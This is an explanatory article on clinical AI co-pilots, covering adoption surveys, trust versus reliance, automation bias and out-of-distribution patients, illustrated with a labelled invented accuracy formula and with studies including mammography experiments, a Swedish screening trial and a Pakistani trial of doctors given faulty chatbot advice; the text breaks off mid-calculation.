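# AI co-pilots in clinical practice: calibrating clinicians' trust and handling cases outside the training data

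## Clinical AI co-pilots, trust and unfamiliar cases: the basic ideas

A clinical AI co-pilot is an AI system that advises a clinician during care. The advice may be a mark on a scan, a risk score, an answer to a typed question or a warning about a prescription, and the clinician decides whether to follow, change or reject it. The hope is that the clinician and the software will catch each other's mistakes. How well this works depends on whether the clinician can tell good advice from bad, which is hardest when a patient is unlike those the system was trained on.

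Regulators rely on the same hope. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, reports that the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems and that the US Food and Drug Administration has a guiding principle on how the human and the AI perform as a team. Neither measure guarantees that the overseer will notice an error.

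### The main kinds of co-pilot

Image readers are the most studied type. They examine X-rays, mammograms or live video from a colonoscope, and mark suspicious regions or score the whole image. Some act as a second reader after the doctor, while others scan first and show the doctor where to look. Strong and colleagues reviewed 140 studies, 88 of which were on diagnostic interpretation, a category that includes image reading.

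Risk alarms estimate the probability that a patient will deteriorate, using vital signs and laboratory results as they arrive in the patient's record, and alert staff when that probability crosses a threshold. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a common target. A lower threshold catches more sick patients but also causes alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing alerts after too many unhelpful ones.

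A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers in ordinary language. Clinicians can ask it about a dose, a guideline or the conditions that could explain a set of symptoms. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) describes one such service, OpenEvidence, as a dominant tool for decisions at the point of care, and sees its rise as a sign that doctors often bypass their hospitals' IT gatekeepers.

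Background checkers read what the clinician enters, without waiting for a question, and interrupt only when something looks wrong. They developed from programs that intercepted dangerous drug combinations. Wong, Han and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* that those programs ran on fixed rules and thresholds and gave no explicit measure of uncertainty. A checker that uses an LLM can comment on a whole treatment plan.

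The four kinds of co-pilot differ in when they give the clinician information. An image reader typically gives an opinion on every case, whereas an LLM adviser covers only what the clinician thinks to ask about. An alarm or a background checker is silent most of the time, and the clinician has to decide what the silence means.

### Use and stated trust in 2026

Figures from 2025 are already out of date. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing* reports that 74% of doctors use AI at work at least weekly in 2026, up from 38% a year earlier, and 52% use it daily. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that more than half of US physicians also said they use AI daily in a survey published in November 2026 by Doximity, a professional network for physicians.

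Much of this use is reading and paperwork, and the share that counts as co-piloting depends heavily on how the survey worded the question. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the headline figure of 81% covers "awareness or use", while 72% of physicians had brought at least one application into their practice. The most common application was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, and only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis. Wolters Kluwer reports that 41% of doctors use AI for "diagnosis support or checking drug interactions", a broader category. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and Wolters Kluwer sells clinical information, so their figures are best read as approximate.

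Usage logs are better evidence. An October 2026 study in the medical journal *JAMA* covered about 950,000 US clinicians who used OpenEvidence. Monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and 51.9% of queries concerned clinical decisions, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Clinicians often asked about specialties other than their own. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that the share of such questions ranged from 35% in one specialty to 88% in emergency medicine. It also notes that three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and that the study measured use, so it cannot show whether the answers were right or whether patients did better.

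Clinicians use AI much more than they say they trust it. In the *Survey* (2026) by epocrates, which makes a clinical reference app, about seven in ten of 519 clinicians used AI at work, and 82% cited lack of trust as a problem, as did 89% of those who used AI. The company's headline that clinicians "do not trust" AI is a stronger claim than these numbers support. In the nurses' edition of *Clinician of the Future* (2026), a global survey by the publisher Elsevier, 42% called AI tools trustworthy, and 41% of nurses used them for work, compared with 57% of doctors. According to Yesil's *Daily AI Use Exposes Hospital Policy Deficit* (2026), three in four physicians in the November Doximity survey had caught mistakes in AI output, and only 28% reported clear policies on AI where they worked.

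The people who use AI most readily also complain most about trust. Both can be true because what people believe about a tool is separate from how they use it.

### Trust, reliance and calibrated reliance

Trust is a clinician's belief about how dependable the system is, while reliance is whether the clinician follows, changes or rejects its advice. A doctor with a full waiting room may follow advice from a system she has little trust in, and another may overrule a system he trusts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review, centres on this distinction and argues that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on AI at the right moments.

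Calibrated reliance, which Raees and Papangelis call "appropriate reliance", means following the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. A high rate of agreement with the AI is not enough to show whether a clinician's reliance is calibrated. If the system is right 95% of the time, a clinician who accepts everything will also be right 95% of the time without exercising any judgement.

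Agreement is also a flawed measure because the clinician may have reached the same answer without the advice. Researchers usually address this by recording the clinician's answer before and after the advice appears and counting the changes. Raees and Papangelis found 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used a sequence like this. However, 20 of the 22 also used novices, mostly on tasks from education, business or leisure, so it is unclear how much the findings apply to experienced physicians. Attempts to improve reliance had mixed results. Seven studies reported that it improved, five reported that it got worse, and six reported no clear effect.

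Medical research has mostly measured trust as a belief. Strong and colleagues found that 57 of the 140 studies they reviewed measured trust explicitly, and 41 of those 57 used self-report, such as a questionnaire. Self-reports can show that doctors like a tool, but not whether they overrule it when they should.

These ideas are older than medical AI and come from research on people who supervised automatic machinery. Wong and colleagues trace them to Lisanne Bainbridge's essay *Ironies of Automation*, which described how automation meant to make work more efficient can complicate it when the machine's abilities differ from what operators expect. In 1987 Bonnie Muir proposed the first model centred on trust in automation, aiming to calibrate how much people relied on decision aids. Ten years later Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named the problems that can arise, including "misuse" for relying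 on automation too much and "disuse" for neglecting it.

In 2004, John Lee and Katrina See set out three grounds on which people come to trust automation. Performance is how well the system does its task, process is how it works, and purpose is what its designers built it to do. Wong and colleagues apply these to clinical care, where performance means accuracy and robustness, process means established procedures and safeguards, and purpose means the interests of patients and staff. The three grounds can support different levels of trust for a single patient. An accuracy figure from last year's patients is evidence of performance on similar patients. To judge whether it applies to a particular patient, a clinician needs to know something about process, especially which patients the system learned from.

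Wong and colleagues also draw the standard graph of calibrated trust. The horizontal axis shows how trustworthy a system is, and the vertical axis shows how trustworthy its users think it is. Users on the diagonal have calibrated trust, those above it trust too much, and those below it trust too little. The graph is useful, but it places each system at a single point, even though a co-pilot may deserve a lot of trust for one patient and very little for the next.

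### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without giving enough weight to contrary evidence. It is one cause of over-reliance, but not the only one. A clinician can weigh all the evidence carefully and still follow wrong advice because the advice was plausible and the evidence was limited.

The bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice. For example, an AI image reader marks a harmless shadow as a tumour, and a radiologist who would have passed over it on her own orders a biopsy. An error of omission is failing to act because no advice came. For example, a patient is growing confused and breathing fast, but the nurse puts off calling the doctor because the sepsis alarm has not sounded. Errors of omission are harder to detect afterwards because the record contains no bad recommendation. They are also the kind to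 expect with alarms and background checkers, whose users can easily come to treat silence as an all-clear.

Over-trust in medical machines has killed people. Wong and colleagues cite the Therac-25, a 1980s radiotherapy machine whose software faults exposed patients to massive overdoses, as a case in which operators relied too heavily on automation and had no independent check. Under-trust also causes harm, but less visibly. In the same review, they note that clinicians override many medication warnings, and that researchers have linked those overrides to a higher risk of prescribing errors and patient harm.

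Clinicians can check an answer about their own specialty against what they know, but they have less to check it against when the question falls outside that specialty. The French-language commentary *OpenEvidence* (2026) says that doctors often consult OpenEvidence where its answers are hardest to verify, which raises the risk of automation bias. Citations help less than one might expect, because the tool can misinterpret a real source. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 early evaluations, found no invented citations but did find errors of interpretation. Answers were strongest on questions that a guideline settles and more variable on complex cases.

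### Training data and unfamiliar patients

A model's training distribution is the range and mix of patients, records and practices in the data it learned from. The mix matters as well as the range. Two hospitals may both treat patients aged 18 to 95, but one may see mostly students and the other mostly pensioners.

Distribution shift is a change in patients, equipment or practice between the training data and the place or time of use. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner whose images have a different contrast, or a laboratory may change its assay. Doctors may also start routinely ordering a blood test that they used to reserve for very sick patients, so that the presence of the test in a record no longer indicates danger. Such changes can make the model less accurate across a whole ward even when every individual case looks normal.

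An out-of-distribution case is a single case unlike those in the training data, so the model's past accuracy is a poor guide to how it will perform on that case. Such a case can appear on the first day of use, even in the hospital that supplied the data. It can also be a combination of familiar features that the data lacked, such as a common infection in a patient with a common transplant and an unusual drug.

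Rarity is easily confused with being out of distribution, but the two are different. If a disease affects one patient in 10,000, a database of five million patients would contain about 500 cases, perhaps enough for a model to learn the pattern and for its developers to measure its performance. Pregnancy is common, but if the developers left pregnant women out of the training data, every pregnant patient is out of distribution. A clinician's sense that a case is unusual is therefore an imperfect warning that the model may be unreliable. She may distrust the model on a rare disease that it handles well and trust it on a common type of patient missing from its training data.

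A hospital can ask the developer of an image reader or a sepsis model which patients were in the training data. This is harder with LLM advisers, because their training text is vast and developers seldom describe it in detail. For most clinical questions, clinicians therefore can't tell whether the model was trained on anything similar.

### Two meanings of calibration

A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If such a model gives 80% confidence to each of a thousand answers, about 800 of them are correct. A clinician's trust is well calibrated when her belief about the system's reliability matches its real reliability. Either kind of calibration can exist without the other. A hurried doctor may ignore the probabilities from a well-calibrated model. If a model is overconfident, a doctor who has learned this from experience can discount its numbers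 and end up with about the right degree of trust.

A user who asks an LLM how confident it is will usually get a percentage, so Sam Ashoo, a physician quoted by epocrates, overstates the problem when he complains that AI never offers a measure of its uncertainty. But the percentage is useful only if the model is well calibrated for the kind of patient in question, and calibration is a property of groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model states 90% confidence for every patient. It is right for 90% of ordinary patients, who make up 95% of the total, and for 50% of the unusual ones, who make up the rest. Overall it is right 88% of the time. In a hospital-wide check, the model would look almost perfectly calibrated, because 88% is close to the stated 90%, but its stated confidence would be 40 points too high for the unusual patients. A clinician who had learned from experience to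 trust the model "about 88%" would also trust it too much for those patients. One proposed solution is abstention, in which the model gives no prediction when it lacks grounds for one.

### How advice changes the accuracy of the team

A short formula shows how the AI's accuracy and the clinician's reliance combine. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy. Let *c* be the share of right advice that the clinician follows and *w* the share of wrong advice that she follows. Let *r* be her accuracy after she has rejected wrong advice. The accuracy of the team, *T*, is then

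**T = a·c + (1 − a)(1 − w)·r**

The first term counts the cases in which the AI is right and the clinician follows its advice. The second counts those in which the AI is wrong and the clinician rejects its advice and finds the right answer. All other cases end in error. The formula assumes that each case has only one right answer, so a clinician who rejects correct advice always ends up with a wrong one. For the formula to apply to an alarm, silence has to count as advice that nothing is wrong.

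Here is an invented example. A clinician working alone is right in 80% of ordinary cases and 70% of unusual ones, and 5% of her patients are unusual. Her overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.795. She then gets a co-pilot that is right in 90% of ordinary cases and 50% of unusual ones. She follows 95% of its right advice and 60% of its wrong advice, and is right 70% of the time after rejecting wrong advice. For ordinary patients

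T = 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.883,

and for unusual patients

T = 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.615.

Overall accuracy rises from 0.795 to about 0.87, which means roughly 75 more correct decisions per 1,000 patients. But among the 50 unusual patients, the number of correct decisions falls from 35 when the clinician works alone to about 31 with the co-pilot. If a trial reported only overall accuracy, the co-pilot would appear clearly successful despite this decline.

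The harm comes from *w*, which is 0.60 in both groups because the clinician in this example has no sign that the AI has become unreliable. Simply being more suspicious may not be enough to prevent this harm. The table adds two other invented clinicians with the same AI and the same *r*, one who is suspicious of everything and one who is better at telling right advice from wrong.

| | Clinician alone | Trusting (c = 0.95, w = 0.60) | Suspicious (c = 0.80, w = 0.10) | Discerning (c = 0.95, w = 0.30) |
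|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 0.800 | 0.883 | 0.783 | 0.904 |
| Unusual cases | 0.700 | 0.615 | 0.715 | 0.720 |
| All cases | 0.795 | 0.870 | 0.780 | 0.895 |

The generally suspicious clinician avoids the AI's mistakes on unusual patients but rejects so much good advice on everyone else that the team does worse than the clinician working alone. Only the discerning clinician improves on unaided work in both groups by a useful margin, and only she beats the AI's own 0.90 on ordinary cases. The trusting clinician, at 0.883, does slightly worse on those cases than the AI alone. These numbers are invented, but real studies show a similar pattern. An analysis of 52 clinical studies, which Strong and colleagues cite, found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that full complementarity, where the pair outperforms both the person and the AI, is uncommon.

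The formula weights all errors equally, which no clinician would do. In practice, *c*, *w* and *r* also vary with fatigue, seniority and the difficulty of the case, and they probably shift together. A doctor who asks an LLM about a complicated patient outside her specialty is less able to spot wrong advice, so *w* rises, and less able to find the right answer herself after rejecting it, so *r* falls. If the case is also unlike the model's training data, *a* falls at the same time.

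## Radiologists who followed wrong ratings on mammograms

When radiologists read a mammogram (a breast X-ray), they assign it a category on a standard scale, BI-RADS, which helps to decide whether the woman comes back for tests. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested what radiologists do when an AI suggests the wrong category. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested category. The suggestion was right for all of the first ten and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

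The AI was simulated. Pictures in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), show that the software imitated a real system, with an image-evaluation step followed by a heat map. RSNA also published the study. The table gives the share of correct ratings, with group sizes from RSNA and years of experience from *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

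| Group | Radiologists | Average experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups scored almost the same when the suggestion was right, each departing from correct advice about one time in five, but their scores differed when it was wrong. Across the 40 later mammograms, the rates in the table work out to about 62% correct for the inexperienced group, 64% for the middle group and 71% for the very experienced group. A person who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70%.

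The radiologists would probably have made some of these errors without the wrong suggestions. The study compared ratings made with right and wrong suggestions but included no unaided readings of the same images, so the fall in accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% doesn't isolate the harm done by the wrong ones. But the errors did lean towards the advice. When the suggested category was too high, the inexperienced radiologists scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

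### How a good start builds trust

Ten correct suggestions in a row are evidence that a system is accurate. A system that is right 70% of the time, as this one was on the later mammograms, would produce such a run only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). A radiologist who checked the first ten suggestions against her own reading and then relaxed was drawing a fairly sensible conclusion from a record the researchers had arranged. In Lee and See's terms, she was judging the system on performance and had no information about process that might have warned her of a change. A hospital could mislead its radiologists in the same way by accident if a software update made a dependable system less accurate.

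Reading times fell during the experiment for both inexperienced and experienced readers. This is consistent with readers checking less as they trusted the ratings more, but practice with the software would also make them faster.

Experience helps because it gives radiologists a firmer opinion of their own to weigh against the AI's suggestion. AuntMinnie reports that the inexperienced readers were less confident in their own ratings. The five veterans agreed with right suggestions as often as the juniors did but resisted wrong ones more often, so they were better at telling the two apart rather than more suspicious of the AI in general. They still misrated more than half of the cases where the AI was wrong. Neighbouring BI-RADS categories can both look defensible on an ambiguous image, and years of reading mammograms teach a radiologist little about where a particular AI goes wrong.

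Other image-reading studies differ on how much seniority protects readers from being misled by wrong AI results. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* covers nine readers who looked for weak, bulging arteries in brain scans. False AI findings cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each group had only 30 readings, so the lack of change among very experienced readers is a rough estimate.

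Clinicians can also be wrong to reject an AI's answer. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy Across Clinician Experience*, clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. When the two differed, professors accepted the AI's answer 66% of the time and senior residents 84%. But when professors rejected it, their final diagnosis was right in only 11 of 26 cases. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that experienced clinicians trust AI less on average, which may suit them as a group, but that individuals often could not tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

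### Real errors by a real system

The researchers chose the simulated AI's errors and made it wrong on 30% of the later mammograms, far more often than a usable screening system would be. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) says that simulated reading experiments can suggest an effect but not establish it.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) avoids one of these objections by using a commercial system and the mistakes it actually made. Ten readers from the UK's National Health Service screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided and then again with the AI six weeks later. For the 14 cancers in the set that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. These were errors of omission, and the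 readers made them despite their long experience.

False marks had the opposite effect from the one in the 2023 experiment. On 14 cancer-free examinations that the AI had wrongly marked, specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. In one such case, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers marked a false finding when they worked alone and two did so with the AI, whose marks carried suspicion scores of 35% or less. The low scores may have reassured them. Both changes amount to fewer women recalled, and the AI round always came second, so the readers may have been less inclined to recall anyone the second time. The set was also small and had a high share of AI errors, 28 out of 60 examinations.

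### The Swedish screening trial

The strongest evidence from ordinary screening, by contrast, favors AI support. A randomized trial in south-west Sweden assigned about 106,000 women to either AI-supported screening or the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, report that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so AI support did not raise the rate of false alarms. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that chance could explain.

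The radiologists had a good deal of freedom to disagree with the AI, which scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination scoring 1 to 9, and two read each one scoring 10. They could see the score from the start but were told to switch on the AI's marks only at the end of their own reading. They were also told to recall every woman in about the highest-risk 1%, except for obvious false positives. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that they recalled only 38.9% of that group.

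Although errors were rare across the whole programme, the radiologists had reason to be selective, because most of the AI's strongest warnings led to no cancer diagnosis at screening. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, the trial's first report, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, covers 80,000 women and reports 490 of these top-risk flags. Screening found cancer in 136 of the flagged women. The radiologists filtered the flags well enough to keep false alarms level.

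This is compatible with the reader experiments, because a trial measures the average over all patients. In the first report, the AI gave low scores, from 1 to 7, to 30,464 women, and screening found six cancers among them, so a radiologist who relaxes over such cases will rarely be wrong. If the AI misses one cancer in ten, and readers' detection of those cancers falls by 32 points, as it did in the UK experiment, overall sensitivity drops by 3.2 points. A gain of four points on the other nine-tenths would add 3.6 points, more than offsetting the loss. Jessie Gommers makes a similar argument in RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms*, where she calls the risk of erroneous AI information relatively low because AI reads mammograms about as well as radiologists do. That is true for screening as a whole, but it doesn't reduce the risk to a woman whose cancer the AI has missed.

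Detection did not rise for every type of cancer. Invasive lobular cancer, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, was the main type that the AI-supported group detected less often, with 31 cases against 40. The difference may well be due to chance. Hernström and colleagues considered whether the AI gives these tumours low scores, but note that an earlier retrospective study does not support this.

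Lång and colleagues took the unchanged false-positive rate as a sign that the AI had not introduced a harmful automation bias. That argument covers only errors of commission. The later figures on interval cancers are a better test for errors of omission, and they are reassuring, because more cancers should have surfaced between rounds if low scores had made radiologists careless on a large scale. The trial's safeguards may be part of the reason. Readers examined the images before they saw any AI marks, a second radiologist read the high-risk cases, and difficult cases could go to a consensus meeting. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience of screen reading. The trial tested the whole arrangement at once, so its results can't show how much each part mattered.

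### Whether feedback corrects trust

When a radiologist recalls a woman after screening, further tests soon show whether she has cancer. If the radiologist sends her home, a missed cancer may not be discovered for two years. Radiologists therefore often learn whether the AI's positive ratings were correct, but rarely learn whether its negative ratings were.

The Swedish radiologists may have come to trust the AI more as they used it. The advantage in cancer detection was 20% in the first report and 29% in the full trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that readers got used to the system and perhaps gained trust from the test results of women they had recalled. Subtracting the first report's counts from the final ones leaves roughly 94 cancers with AI and 59 without among the last 26,000 women, so the relative advantage was much larger towards the end of the trial. The principal investigator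 was the only reader who knew the early results, so the headline figures could not have encouraged the others. But these numbers are small, and the explanation is conjecture because the reports include no measure of trust. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of the AI's safety could itself lead to over-reliance in time.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians feedback that contradicted the AI. Across two experiments, 223 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were unrelated to recovery in both experiments. In the first, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their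 label. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it.

The physicians followed the labels. They treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others in the first experiment, and 78% and 37% in the second. Afterwards, they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. In the experiment where the correct rating was 50 for both groups, they rated it 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the others. In the experiment where the drug was useless and the correct rating was zero, they rated it 67.6 and 47.2.

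The physicians' own choices helped hide the error. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover and only 48% of the others, because more of the first group got the drug. A physician who kept a rough tally of recoveries by label would have thought the AI was right. To catch the mistake, she had to compare the two labels among treated patients and again among untreated patients, but she had left very few "highly sensitive" patients untreated. Doctors who act on a risk label in real care create the same difficulty.

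Only 105 of the 223 physicians, those in the first experiment, rated the AI's reliability. Their average rating, given after all 60 outcomes, was 3.65 out of 5. Those who rated it higher did not follow the labels significantly more, another case in which stated trust did not match reliance. Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to the label could be reasonable when the disease is unknown and there is no other information. The same team had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public with labels that were not presented as the work of an AI, so the effect may come from classification itself.

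*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) describes a pilot in which 59 nurses and nine physicians each judged 21 vignettes in sequence. After every decision, the screen showed whether the AI had been right, and the participant won or lost ten points. The AI was right on the first four vignettes, wrong on the next two and wrong on 11 of the 21 overall. Half of the participants saw one series of vignettes and half saw another.

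On a seven-point scale, trust in one series rose from 5.04 to 5.38 over the four right answers and dropped to 3.56 at the first wrong one. Participants gave that rating before they saw the feedback, so they had noticed something wrong in the advice itself, yet 28 of the 68 accepted it. Over the whole pilot, they accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected about 16% of the right ones (counting unrecorded answers as rejections). Trust kept falling in one series and held roughly steady in the other.

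Repeated correction did not make participants better at rejecting bad advice. They accepted 41% of wrong recommendations at the first error and about 51% over the next ten. The vignettes differed, and the later errors may have been harder to spot. One series also had a 45-second limit, and most participants were nurses, who do not usually diagnose alone. All participants received feedback, so the pilot had no comparison group without it.

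## Physicians given faulty chatbot advice in Pakistan

The radiologists in the mammogram experiment saw the AI's rating on every image, whether they wanted it or not. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) gave faulty chatbot advice to physicians who could choose whether to open it and had been taught how such advice goes wrong. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran from June to August 2025, and *NEJM AI* published it in April 2026.

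Forty-four physicians took part, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy that covered what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. They could consult ordinary reference sources and, for each vignette, a recommendation from GPT-4o, a model from the makers of ChatGPT. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, got the recommendations as the model had written them. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a summary service linked to the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

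*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that worsened through the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, an autoimmune disease that weakens the muscles. The altered recommendation was amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the motor nerves, and it cited an electrical test of the muscles that was not in the case. A doctor could have caught this by rereading the vignette. The trial's registration, LUMS's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the planted errors as subtle, but ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

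### How far the scores fell

For each vignette, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. The best first diagnosis earned 18 points, a reasonable alternative earned nine, and every other item earned at most one. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group had written them.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six | Raw gap | Adjusted gap (95% confidence interval) |
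|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The spread of the first-diagnosis scores is close to what all-or-nothing marking would produce, so few answers can have earned the nine points for a reasonable alternative. The percentages in the second row are therefore roughly the shares of first diagnoses that were correct. If every physician finished all six vignettes, about 119 of 132 first diagnoses were correct in one group and about 100 of 132 in the other.

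The raw gap is the difference between the two groups' scores. The adjusted gap is a statistical model's estimate of what that difference would be if the groups were alike in the other respects the model includes. With only 22 people in each group, random assignment can easily leave one group with the stronger diagnosticians. The adjusted gap is 2.4 points larger than the raw one, which suggests that the group given faulty advice had the stronger diagnosticians and would have scored slightly higher than the other if both had received the same advice. The raw gap lies well inside the adjusted gap's confidence interval, so the choice between them matters little.

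Both gaps understate the effect of a single faulty answer, because they average over six vignettes and both groups had unaltered advice on three of them. If the six were about equally hard and the errors didn't affect the other three, the whole fall in correct first diagnoses came from the three with faulty advice, where it would have been about 29 points, from 90% to 62%. Among physicians who opened the faulty advice, the fall may have been nearer 40 points, since the errors could not have affected those who never looked.

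The scoring also affects the headline figure. An earlier registration, LUMS's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave the best first diagnosis two points, the same as a single well-chosen next step. If physicians named one finding for and one against each diagnosis, the first diagnosis made up 2 of 23 points on that scale and 18 of 30 on the later one. The chatbot's errors lowered first diagnoses more than the rest of the answers, so the heavier weighting probably widened the gap in the overall score. The fall in correct first diagnoses is the more reliable result because it would be the same on either scale.

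### The missing group without AI

The trial compared physicians given faulty advice with physicians given sound advice, and no group worked without AI. The 29-point gap therefore combines the help that the faulty-advice group missed with any harm the AI did by leading them away from diagnoses they would have reached alone. About 18 of the 29 points would be harm if unaided physicians would have been right on 80% of the altered vignettes, and none would be if they would have been right on 60%.

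The same team's previous trial did have a group without a chatbot. LUMS reports that 58 physicians with the same amount of training averaged 71% when they had GPT-4o and 43% when they had only conventional online resources. They too had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes, according to *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. The 73.3% scored with half of the advice corrupted compares well with those figures. The comparison is loose, since the cases and the marking may have differed, but physicians with a chatbot that was wrong half the time may still have done better than they would have without one.

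Other studies show that wrong advice can make people less accurate than they are without help. In a 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour, which Bihorac summarizes, the accuracy of 457 US clinicians fell 11.3 points below their unaided baseline when they saw systematically biased AI predictions. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomized 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations lowered the students' accuracy compared with no explanation, and correct explanations did not significantly improve it.

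The rate of planted errors makes the trial a poor guide to how much accuracy an ordinary clinic would lose. If one answer in 20 were faulty and each faulty answer still lowered accuracy on its case by 29 points, overall accuracy would drop by about 1.4 points. But the effect of each error might change, because physicians who rarely see a mistake may check less. The researchers also planted their errors in cases that the physicians usually got right with GPT-4o's unaltered help. A model's own errors are more likely in hard or unfamiliar cases, where physicians are also less likely to notice them.

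### The dispute over automation bias

Qazi and colleagues conclude that the errors lowered performance "by inducing automation bias, even in AI-trained physicians", and they call for safeguards before widespread clinical use. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to the automation-bias interpretation, arguing that wrong information from a colleague misleads doctors too, and that the right response to advice depends on how well the AI and the physician each perform on the task. If both points are true, wrong advice will sometimes mislead even a sensible person, so a lower score alone doesn't show a bias towards machines.

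The premise about colleagues is well supported. In *Do as AI say*, physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice, whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or a human. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) is a news report on a randomized study in which internal medicine faculty adopted advice at nearly the same rate whether they believed it came from an AI or a human. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians did rate AI advice above human advice, but all of the advice was correct.

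A doctor who accepts a diagnosis of ALS for a patient with the antibodies of myasthenia gravis has given too little weight to contrary evidence, whoever suggested ALS. If she would have made the same mistake with a colleague, "automation bias" may be the wrong name for it, but it is still a mistake. Colleagues are also easier to question. Bihorac notes that if a resident proposed ALS, she could ask which finding had suggested it and how the resident explained the drooping eyelids. Few residents would cite a test that nobody had done, so doctors get little practice at looking for that kind of error.

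The premise about relative performance has more force. Suppose a physician is right in 70% of cases when she works alone, the AI is right in 90%, and their errors are independent. When exactly one of them is right, the probability that it is the AI is

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.79.

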